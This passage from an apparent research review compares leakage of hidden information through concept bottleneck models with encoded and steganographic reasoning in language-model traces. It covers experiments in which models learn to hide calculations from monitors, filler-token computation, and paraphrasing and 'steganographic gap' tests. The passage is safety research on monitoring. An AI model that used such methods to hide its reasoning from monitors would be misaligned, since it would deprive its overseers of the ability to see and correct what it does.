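They mainly report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Half of the "yes" cases have both u and v positive, and the other half have one of each sign. Half of the "no" cases have both negative, and the other half again have one of each. A "yes" and a "no" tie only when both have mixed signs, which happens in a quarter of pairs, and the "yes" case wins all the other pairs. So

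AUC = 3/4 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 0.875.

A jointly trained soft CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999, which is possible only if its two concept values also encoded the sign of w almost every time u and v disagreed.

In a hypothetical code, the scores for two concepts, u and v, could also carry information about w. The score for u is 0.9 or 0.7 when u is positive and 0.3 or 0.1 when u is negative, and it takes the higher of the two values whenever w is positive. The score for v follows the same rule.

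| Signs of u, v, w | Label | Number of hard concepts true | Soft scores for u and v | Total of soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | yes | 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 |
| + + − | yes | 2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 |
| + − + | yes | 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| − + + | yes | 1 | 0.3, 0.9 | 1.2 |
| + − − | no | 1 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| − + − | no | 1 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| − − + | no | 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| − − − | no | 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |

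Every "yes" now has a total above 1 and every "no" a total below 1, so a label predictor that adds the two scores is always right. A person looking at the concept layer would see nothing wrong, because both concepts are correct in every row and the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 looks like ordinary variation in confidence.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested how well each concept value alone predicted the sign of w and got an AUC of about 0.75. This doesn't show that the leak was small. A single score in the invented code has an AUC of exactly 0.75, even though it completely reveals the sign of w. AUC is high only when scores tend to rise with w, and in this code a score of 0.7 (w negative) ranks above a score of 0.3 (w positive). The trained network may have used a different code.

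Concept values leaked information even when the list named all three concepts. Each value predicted the other two with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67, although the concepts are independent. Leakage also persisted when w was left off the list and a spare unnamed unit was added that could hold information about w. The spare unit's AUC for w varied widely from run to run, and the two named values still predicted w with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

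### Two measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one score for leakage about the label and another for leakage about other concepts. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for its predicted value and Y for the label. Task leakage means that I(Ĉᵢ; Y) exceeds I(Cᵢ; Y), so the predicted concept tells you more about the label than the true concept would. The score expresses the excess as a share of the uncertainty in the label:

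task leakage = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

Inter-concept leakage compares two different concepts, i and j. It means that their predicted values share more information than their true values do:

inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The subtraction matters because true concepts are often correlated. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). Since the two are correlated in patients, some shared information is legitimate. But if a model's predicted grade contains more information about stage than the true grade does, it will mislead a doctor who reads it as a finding about grade alone.

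In the invented code, the true sign of u changes the probability of a "yes" to 3/4 or 1/4, which gives 0.19 bits of information about the label. The soft score for u also reveals the sign of w, so it determines the label half the time and leaves an even chance otherwise, which gives 0.5 bits. Task leakage is the difference divided by the label's one bit of uncertainty, or 0.31. The true signs of u and v share no information, but their soft scores share the sign of w, which is one bit. Each soft score takes four equally likely values and so has two bits of uncertainty, which makes inter-concept leakage 1/2.

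Concept accuracy cannot replace these leakage measures. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on pictures of simple three-dimensional objects, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points. Across six versions of their datasets, such losses correlated with both task leakage (0.54 to 0.84) and inter-concept leakage (0.48 to 0.86).

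Besides joint training with too little weight on the concepts, the study identifies design choices that cause leakage. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine, even though the concept list was complete. A linear label predictor can't represent a rule in which one concept matters only when another is present, so training tends to encode the combination in the concept values instead.

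Both measures can miss leakage because they examine concept values only singly and in pairs. Suppose the score for u also encodes an irrelevant detail of the input that is as random as a coin toss, and the score for v also encodes whether that detail matches the sign of w. Neither score alone contains any information about w, and the two share no information with each other, so both measures are zero. Yet w can be worked out from the two scores together. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce this arrangement, but a zero on both measures can't rule it out.

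### A model with almost no leakage and an open bypass

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, computed both scores for four kinds of concept model. The task was to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by their body parts. The researchers generated the robots, so they knew the exact sorting rule. For feet, the concept list deliberately included only the six shapes in the training pictures, while 40% of the test robots had one of four other shapes.

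The models tested included a standard CBM and three variants. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, the ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution, and the ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
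| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The ECBM's concept values show little leakage but play no part in its ordinary predictions, so low leakage isn't enough reason to trust the model. It predicts the label from the image and uses the concept values only after someone corrects a concept. Both leakage measures describe what the concept values contain and can't detect when a model bypasses them, so a monitor would also need the causal test.

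A model can also have a leakage score above zero without using the leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the models' own answers rounded to yes or no, which removes any extra information without changing which concepts are marked as present. The standard CBM's accuracy stayed the same, so its label predictor was gaining nothing from extra information in the concept scores. On the robot data used for this test, the CEM lost 18 points and the ProbCBM nearly as many, though the swap removes more from these models because it replaces a whole list of numbers for each concept. When they trained a CBM variant on concepts labelled by CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the same swap lowered accuracy by 11 points, so that variant did depend on leaked information.

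The leakage figures come from a single training run. Parisini and colleagues also caution against comparing information estimates for single numbers with estimates for lists of numbers, so the gap between the standard CBM and the CEM is only approximate. The ECBM's near-zero score is more dependable because the model's design explains it.

### Passing on only yes or no

The obvious way to prevent this leakage is to round each concept's probability to "yes" or "no". *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs both have. If the model makes "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats and does the opposite for dogs, the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities. With hard (rounded) concepts, both animals get "yes" for both concepts, so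 the label predictor can no longer distinguish them.

Havasi and colleagues train the label predictor of their hard CBM on the true yes-or-no concepts. To classify a picture, they draw 200 sets of yes-or-no answers from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting label predictions. These are their results on the bird photographs:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
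| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The middle row is the most striking because that model predicts the right species for four birds in five but almost never gets all 112 concepts right. This is a harsh test, though, since a model that got each concept right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right on only 3% of pictures.

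The hard CBM trails the best soft one by about three points. The gap may be larger with matching label predictors, because Havasi and colleagues gave their hard models a two-layer label predictor and their soft models a linear one.

Hard concepts don't fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing the space of MNIST images with random hyperplanes, with each concept recording which side of one hyperplane an image fell on. They used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to predict whether the digit was even.

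| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each random question gives little information about a picture, but the answers to many of them together identify it fairly well. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take, while Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by definition. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. The true answers to the random questions already predict whether a digit is even, so the predicted answers add no information and the leakage scores would be near zero. But nobody could tell from 100 of those answers why the model said "even". With a long list of concepts, a monitor can face the same difficulty without any leakage in the strict sense.

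Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep it by running the concept predictor many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each result, and passing on the share of runs that gave a "yes". On the digits without 3s and 4s, accuracy stayed at chance (50.2%). On artificial data where the label depended on whether the concept was ambiguous, accuracy rose from 51.9% with plain hard concepts to 95.2%. When they averaged the unrounded probabilities instead, the leak returned, and accuracy on the digits was 64.9%.

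The share of votes is still a real number that varies with the picture, so it isn't minimal in Almudévar and colleagues' sense. But a reader can interpret it, because a 50% share means "unsure". If some leakage is benign, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues, this kind probably is.

### Predicting concepts in sequence, and adding a side channel

Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy lost with hard concepts to predicting each concept separately. Suppose a blurry photograph gives "fur" and "scales" a 50% chance each. A model that samples the two separately will give the animal both a quarter of the time, although no animal on the list has both. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order, using the picture and all the earlier answers, so once it has sampled "fur" it can rule out "scales". This brings species accuracy within a point of the best soft model and gives by far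 the best concept predictions. It also slows training. One pass through a dataset of hospital records took 173 seconds instead of 27.

A concept value can now come from earlier answers as well as from the picture. For example, "no scales" may reflect the earlier answer "fur" more than anything visible in the picture. A reader who counts the two as separate pieces of evidence will be too confident, and an early mistake can spread to later concepts.

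Predicting concepts in sequence can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. For that, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the birds. They measure how much the model needs it with a completeness score,

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts hold. For the CIFAR-100 superclasses, completeness would be 4.3 / 6.6, or about 0.65. They also train a small network to guess the unnamed units from the named concepts, so that a user can switch the channel off and get a prediction that rests on the named concepts alone.

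With the channel on, the hard model matched the accuracy of a leaky soft model trained on the same partial concept list. The information that had leaked through the named concepts now passes through unnamed units. This is an improvement because the named concepts again represent only what their names describe, but the reader still can't see what the rest of the decision depends on. Havasi and colleagues accept that the unnamed units may be uninterpretable. Switching them off restores the full explanation but loses the accuracy they added.

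They also report that correcting concepts by hand works as well with the side channel as without it, and take this as evidence that the channel doesn't displace the concepts. This is weak evidence because Zabounidis and colleagues found that supplying the true concepts also helps models that barely use their predicted ones.

### Removing correlations between concepts

Concept whitening (Chen et al., 2020) gives each concept its own direction in the network's internal space and removes the correlations between directions. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on classifying whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one direction with "is it a 1" and another with "is it a 2", but gave "is it a 3" no direction. They picked a training run that passed all of the method's purity checks, but a small network could still predict any of the three concepts from any single direction with more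 than 95% accuracy.

Part of the reason is that zero correlation only excludes linear relationships. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its own square is zero, although the number determines the square. The checks also reduced each direction's grid of values across the picture to one number, while later parts of the network could use the whole grid. The weights were misleading too, because being a 1 and being a 2 count equally towards being less than 4, but the model gave the direction for 1 a weight of 0.874 and the direction for 2 a weight of 0.056.

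### Penalising the extra information directly

None of these methods puts a price on extra information in a concept value. Almudévar and colleagues do so in their Minimal CBM, which adds a third term to the training loss. For a yes-or-no concept, they fix a target of +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the new term penalises the squared distance between the target and the value that the network computes from the picture:

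loss = label error + β × concept errors + γ × (sum of squared distances from the targets).

The new term pushes all black-winged birds towards the same score for black wings.

The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value before passing it on. Without noise, the label predictor could still pick up a deviation of 0.001 from the target, so shrinking the deviations wouldn't remove the information in them. With noise, a deviation that is typically about 0.1 can carry at most

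½ × log₂(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.007 bits.

The noise is independent for each concept, so if every value depended only on its own concept, combinations of values could not leak information either. This would rule out the leakage that the two leakage scores can miss. In practice, training makes deviations from this condition small but not zero, and they add up. Over 112 concepts, 0.007 bits each comes to about 0.8 bits, roughly a tenth of the information needed to identify one of 200 species.

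The penalty can't replace a missing concept, which is why it reduced the accuracy of Almudévar and colleagues' model so much when two factors were missing from the concept list. A designer with an incomplete list can extend it, accept the lower accuracy, or let the missing information in through a side channel that nobody can read.

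## Encoded and steganographic reasoning in text

Almudévar and colleagues could penalise extra information in a concept value because they knew what each value was supposed to contain. A reasoning trace has no such specification, and a page of text can hold far more hidden information than 112 scores. If a model could reason in text that a monitor can't interpret, the monitor would miss the reasoning even on tasks the model can't do without a trace.

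### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes four behaviours that other papers often conflate. The cafeteria problem (23 apples minus 20 plus 6) can illustrate all four.

| Behaviour | Illustration | Does the model compute in the text? | Does the text look ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
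| Unfaithful trace | The model copies 9 from an answer key, then writes out the sums as if it had done them | No | Yes |
| Steganographic messaging | The model already knows the answer and hides a 9 in a note about the weather | No | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | The model works out 3 and then 9 in a private shorthand that looks like gibberish | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Steganographic reasoning | The model writes a soup recipe, hides the 3 in it, reads the 3 back and adds 6 | Yes | Yes |

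Encoded reasoning lets a model reason for longer than it could without a trace, because the model can read its earlier notes and continue from them. Steganographic reasoning is encoded reasoning disguised so that a monitor has no reason to suspect there is anything to decode. Two related behaviours do not extend a model's reasoning in this way. In steganographic messaging, the trace hides information the model had before it began writing. An unfaithful trace gives a wrong account of where the answer came from, but it contains no hidden message for a monitor to decode.

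Published work uses "encoded" and "steganographic" inconsistently. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, call models "steganographic" when they learned substitutes for words that training penalised. Schulz and colleagues count this as encoded reasoning because the models did not try to make their text look innocuous, and Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, objects to the label for a similar reason. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use the two terms interchangeably and define both by differences in how much readers can get out of the same text. They also reproduce a trace from OpenAI's o3 full of oddly chosen words, and say it's unclear whether these are harmless or an attempt at encoded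 reasoning.

### Hiding a result is easier than hiding the work

According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible explanations. Training so far may have put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over their reasoning traces, or the skill may be hard to learn. They test only the last. They switched off the traces and asked models to hide the calculation in the visible answer instead, so poor control over the trace couldn't explain a failure.

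In the steganographic condition, a model had to answer an ordinary question and record each step of an unrelated calculation in its answer without making the answer look odd. For messaging, the prompt supplied the intermediate values and the model only had to hide them. For encoded reasoning, the model did the calculation in an illegible format and had no ordinary question to answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored how suspicious the answers looked.

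The calculations were running totals and a shell game, in which a ball moves among five cups. A Transformer can in principle work out many steps of a running total in parallel without writing any of them down. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that a network of fixed depth can't do this for a shell game of unlimited length. If they're right, the model has to record where the ball is when the game is long enough.

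Schulz and colleagues first tried prompting alone, giving eight models instructions and worked examples. Several models hid supplied values accurately without looking suspicious, but almost none could do the same with values they had to calculate. Typically the first few hidden values were correct and the rest were no better than chance. The researchers think the models computed the first steps internally and then hid the results, which is steganographic messaging rather than reasoning. On the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately, and only GPT-5.5 benefited from encoded reasoning.

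Reinforcement learning produced the same order of difficulty. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the values correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A model might fail under reinforcement learning because it never happens to produce the right behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on finished examples. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly.

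| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
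| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | – | – |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps to learn. When models learned steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence that the models couldn't learn it, because the researchers stopped Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, at twice the messaging budget, which is less than any successful run needed.

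Models could therefore learn both component skills quickly but had trouble combining them. Schulz and colleagues suspect the difficulty comes from how much the model must do in one pass through the network. To write the next word, it has to recover the previous hidden value, update it, hide the new value and continue a sensible answer to the ordinary question. They didn't design the experiments to test this hypothesis.

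### A convenient cover

The result changed when the ordinary question was a packing problem, in which the model tries many combinations of items and reports the best. GPT-5.5 was then the only one of nine models to reason steganographically from a prompt. It tracked a value that switched between two states over 24 steps and got the final state right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. After about twenty steps of reinforcement learning, the mid-sized Qwen model went from chance to recording every value correctly.

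In another version, the reward depended only on the final hidden answer. The mid-sized model made no progress, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. Its hidden intermediate values also became accurate, although nothing rewarded them. The model didn't invent the method for hiding values, which was given in the prompt, but it learned to use it because that helped it get the right answer.

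Schulz and colleagues think a calculation is easy to hide in a packing task because it doesn't matter which combinations the model tries. The model can use those choices for the hidden calculation without making its packing answer any worse. They point out that the transcripts of AI agents are full of similar choices, such as variable names in a program.

To check that the trained models were using the hidden values, the researchers changed one value partway through. After the first three or four steps, no model got back to the correct sequence. Some continued from the wrong value, and others lost track. A model doing the whole calculation internally should have been able to ignore the change, although the researchers caution that the altered text was unlike anything the models had seen in training.

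Schulz and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what models can learn, because the hidden calculations were simple and the models had explicit instructions and detailed feedback. That seems reasonable for the small and mid-sized models they trained. It is much less well supported for the most capable models, because they only prompted those, and the more capable models were the ones that succeeded in the packing experiments. They also acknowledge that a hiding method as easy as packing might exist for ordinary text, though they consider this unlikely.

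### Hidden reasoning against a row of dots

Karpov's *NEST*, first published in February 2026, also measures how much hidden reasoning a prompt can elicit. Its reasoning test covers Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model had to solve an arithmetic problem, an equation or a maze while appearing only to answer an unrelated question. Karpov selected problems that the model could solve with an ordinary reasoning trace but not by answering directly.

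A hidden solution counted as a success only if it was correct and the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't notice it. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. The full stops are a filler-token baseline. Extra tokens may help a model whatever they contain, so the hidden content gets credit only if the model does better with it than with meaningless tokens.

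The success rate was at most 11% in all 18 combinations of model and task, and zero in most. Across the five models, 25 problems were solved only by undetected hidden reasoning and 211 only by the filler tokens.

Opus 4.6 accounts for 128 of those 211. It had three tasks with 50 samples each, so filler was enough on at least 128 of 150 problems that Karpov had chosen because the model couldn't answer them directly. Other filler experiments haven't found gains nearly that large, so the model may have written some actual reasoning among the dots. If so, the filler baseline was too demanding. But the overall conclusion doesn't depend on that baseline, because hidden reasoning also failed to beat direct answers, apart from one combination that could easily be chance.

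Some models ignored the instruction to hide their reasoning, and others refused. Since a refusal counts as a failure, the scores reflect willingness as well as ability. Karpov left out Claude Opus 4.7 because it refused even the preliminary messaging test.

Karpov also tested messaging alone, on 34 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding 92% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had four digits but only 12% when it had fifty. Accuracy rose with each version of Opus. When Opus 4.5 hid single digits, the monitor caught only about 1% of the answers. As in the learnability study, current models can hide a known result from a capable monitor but mostly can't hide the reasoning needed to find one.

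Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting experiments in July 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 only on the packing problem because Claude models often refused the other tasks. GPT-5.5's success at packing already weakens Karpov's conclusion that agents don't yet need monitoring for steganographic reasoning that a prompt can elicit. Neither study covers Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described in September 2026 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its extended thinking and completing covert side tasks. Monitors may therefore not be able to rely for much longer on models' limited control over their reasoning traces.

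### Computation that leaves nothing to decode

A model can also get some benefit from extra text that carries no information, such as a row of dots. Each dot passes through every layer of the network, and at each layer the network can use the question and its internal results at earlier dots. A hundred dots give the model a hundred more places to compute and store something. This computation happens in the activations, so the text contains no code for a monitor to break. It bypasses the text in the same way that a hybrid CBM's side channel bypasses the concepts.

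Filler tokens let the model do more work in parallel, but not carry out a longer chain of steps. If the model writes the same dots whatever it has computed, the dots can't pass a result from the late layers back to the early ones. Korbak and colleagues' premise that very long chains need informative tokens therefore still holds.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small Transformers can learn to use filler tokens on sufficiently complex problems, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks cite later tests by Greenblatt in which the newer Gemini 3 Pro did benefit without any special training. Adding 300 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

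Their own experiments use open models, so they could also examine the activations. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a model trained for reasoning, improved from 31% to 46% with its usual reasoning trace switched off, and it also improved when it wrote the filler itself. Not every task or model benefits this much. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, and the similarly large Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition.

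Brauer and colleagues studied how DeepSeek V3 handled questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to. They used the model's output layer to translate the activations at each dot into tokens. The first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not. A decoding procedure that ended with a language model interpreting the candidate tokens recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values across the four kinds of task.

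The researchers then copied the activations at the dots from one equation problem into another. This changed the answer 35% of the time, and 6% of the time the model gave exactly the answer to the other problem. The activations at the dots therefore affected the answer, but other factors clearly did too. A monitor that reads only the text could not detect this kind of computation, but one with access to the activations could, at least on tasks with such clear intermediate values.

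Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, so ordinary sentences might also serve as filler. Unlike a long row of dots, they would give a reader no reason for suspicion. Some of GPT-5.5's improvement from 46% to 92% on the packing problem may also have come from having more tokens, because Schulz and colleagues compared its result with immediate answers, not with filler, and a Transformer can in principle do that particular calculation in parallel. The altered-value tests suggest that trained models did use what they had hidden, but a filler baseline would be the natural way to check this for GPT-5.5.

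### Rewriting the trace

If a model hides information in its exact choice of words, paraphrasing its reasoning trace should remove that information but keep the visible reasoning. Accuracy should then fall only if the model needed the hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to encode information in their text and proposed paraphrasing as a defence. Karpov reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) paraphrased between 20% and 100% of the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model and found no sign of steganographic reasoning.

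Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, applied the idea to a reasoning model. He took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were almost equally accurate on new problems. Training a fresh copy avoids having to replace a model's words while it reasons, which might lower its accuracy simply by disrupting its reasoning.

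In the discussion below the post, Roger estimates how much encoded reasoning this result could have missed. If paraphrasing removed only a fifth of the hidden information, encoded reasoning would contribute about five times the observed gap in total, or roughly 7 percentage points. Having a trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so most of the benefit would still have come from something that survives paraphrasing. Roger calls this a rough argument, partly because it assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the information removed.

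Anthropic later used the same method on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, no other frontier company has publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning. They doubt that the method can rule it out, and tested it on signals they had planted themselves. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to decide each case from its summary. The correct decision depended on a fact about the applicant that the summary didn't state openly, and the financial details alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. They taught the model six ways to convey the fact, two each through formatting, wording and meaning. The table shows how often the model still decided correctly after another model had rewritten the summary, where chance is 50%.

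| Where the signal was | Original | Light rewriting | Heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Light rewriting, based on Roger's instructions, fully removed only one of the six signals. Heavy rewriting weakened the signals in formatting and wording much more, but it also damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries. In one case, it changed $18,742 in annual expenses to $18,742 in monthly expenses. The signals in meaning survived because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. The researchers had taught the model these signals directly, and codes that arise by themselves during training might be more fragile, so the results don't show that paraphrasing always fails.

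A fall in accuracy is therefore ambiguous. The model may have needed hidden information, or the paraphrase may have lost a step of ordinary reasoning. In Roger's version, the new traces might also be harder to learn from. If accuracy doesn't fall, there may have been no code, the code may have survived the rewriting, or neither copy of the base model may have learned a code that the original model was using. The test also wouldn't reveal computation over filler, since a paraphrase of similar length gives the network about as many places to compute. Roger trained one base model to count to 3,000 before answering, and it performed poorly, but the newer results with filler mean that developers would need to repeat that check for each model.

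Replacing soft concepts with hard ones is a similar test, since it also tries to keep the visible content and remove any other information the values carry. If accuracy falls, the label predictor may have been using leaked information, or it may have lost a legitimate signal of uncertainty. Even if accuracy holds, information may still be leaking through the pattern of yes-or-no answers, as it did with Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts. Paraphrasing has a similar limit, because it preserves any signal encoded in the text's meaning.

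The concept version is easier to interpret because rounding leaves at most one bit per concept, so a designer knows the maximum information that can get through. A paraphrase has no comparable limit. Nobody can list in advance everything a passage is supposed to mean, so nobody can check exactly whether the paraphrase kept all of the reasoning and removed everything else.

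## Whether leakage and steganography are the same failure

Rounding a concept score and paraphrasing a trace test for much the same problem. In both cases, a later stage of the system may be using information in the intermediate step that a human reader can miss even after understanding the visible content correctly. Mahinpei and colleagues' digit classifier distinguished odd digits from even ones by small differences between scores that all meant "no". GPT-5.5 kept track of a hidden calculation through its choice of which packing combinations to try.

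The opportunity to carry extra information is also similar. In *Distilled Representations Research Agenda* (2022), Cunningham trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a shorter code and then reconstruct it. The input was a string of binary digits, and the code had half as many places. Training encouraged each place to hold one digit from the first half of the string. The networks did this, but they also stored the second half as small variations around those values. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a 2022 forum post, describes the equivalent in prose. There are many ways to write that you are hungry, and a model could encode other information in its choice of wording.

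### Comparing what two readers can do

Since mutual information counts hidden and open messages alike, a measure of steganography has to take the reader into account. In February 2026, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues proposed defining steganography by what different readers can do with the same text. One reader, the Receiver, can use any hidden content. The other, the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, and for each of them

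gain = (best score with the text) − (best score without it).

The steganographic gap is then

gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain.

Dividing the gap by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's usefulness that the Sentinel misses.

Suppose the task is to say which of five cups hides a ball. Without the trace, both readers guess and are right 20% of the time. With it, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is right 40% of the time. Their gains are 80 and 20 points, so the gap is 60 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. When the text is a model's own reasoning trace, that model is both the writer and the Receiver.

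Older definitions call a hidden message secure if the text carrying it is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. To apply them to reasoning traces, an auditor would need a collection of traces already known to be innocent. These definitions also give no way to detect a message whose carrier text is perfectly indistinguishable from innocent text. The gap can reveal such a message, provided the message helps the Receiver with the task the auditor has chosen.

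To test the gap as a measure, Anwar and colleagues had a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters write ordinary traces, then gave the Sentinel versions in which a simple letter cipher replaced some of the words. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. A smaller Sentinel produced negative gaps when few words were enciphered, because it was worse at solving the problems alone and so gained more from the trace than the Receiver did.

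In another experiment, models learned to track a coin through a series of flips using code words such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The normalised gap between a model with four code words and a Sentinel that knew none of them was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 when the Sentinel knew two of the four. The gap between a model with two code words and a Sentinel that knew neither was 0.70, even though both of these last two Sentinels lacked two words. The number of unknown words is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader loses. When the researchers made an untrained Qwen model think longer about the traces, it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

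The result also depends on the task. The letter cipher leaves digits unchanged, so a Sentinel could use an enciphered trace to answer the original question almost as well as the Receiver could. But the Sentinel was much worse at detecting remarks about being tested that the researchers had inserted into the trace. An auditor who measured only the first task would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

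The Receiver beat the Sentinel by 27 to 52 points on the six signals planted in loan summaries, where paraphrasing gave ambiguous results. Part of the largest gap came from the Sentinel's unfamiliarity with the style of the summaries. When it rewrote them in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, close to the roughly 70% that the financial details allow. Measuring steganography by this gap therefore also counts information that a reader misses for ordinary reasons.

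In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the code or trained a model to use it, so the results are good evidence that the gap responds to known codes. Finding an unknown code is harder, because the auditor has to guess which task the code helps with and needs correct answers to score performance on that task.

### A concept layer with two readers

The definition also applies to a CBM. The label predictor is the Receiver, and the Sentinel is a reader who takes each concept to mean what its name says. In the invented code where two concepts replaced three, either would be right half the time without the concept layer. With the soft scores, the label predictor is always right, while the Sentinel, who sees only which concepts are present, is right 75% of the time. The gains are 50 and 25 points, so the normalised gap is 0.5. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, the label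 predictor gained 19 points and a Sentinel who read every score as "no" would gain nothing, so the normalised gap is 1.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of Sentinel. A second network trained on the same soft scores and the correct labels would learn to use the leaked information just as well as the first, so the gap would be about zero. Anwar and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to use a positive or negative tone in loan summaries according to the applicant's nationality. The untrained base model predicted the loan decisions from these summaries about as well as the trained model, at around 88%. They call this a public encoding and don't count it as steganographic.

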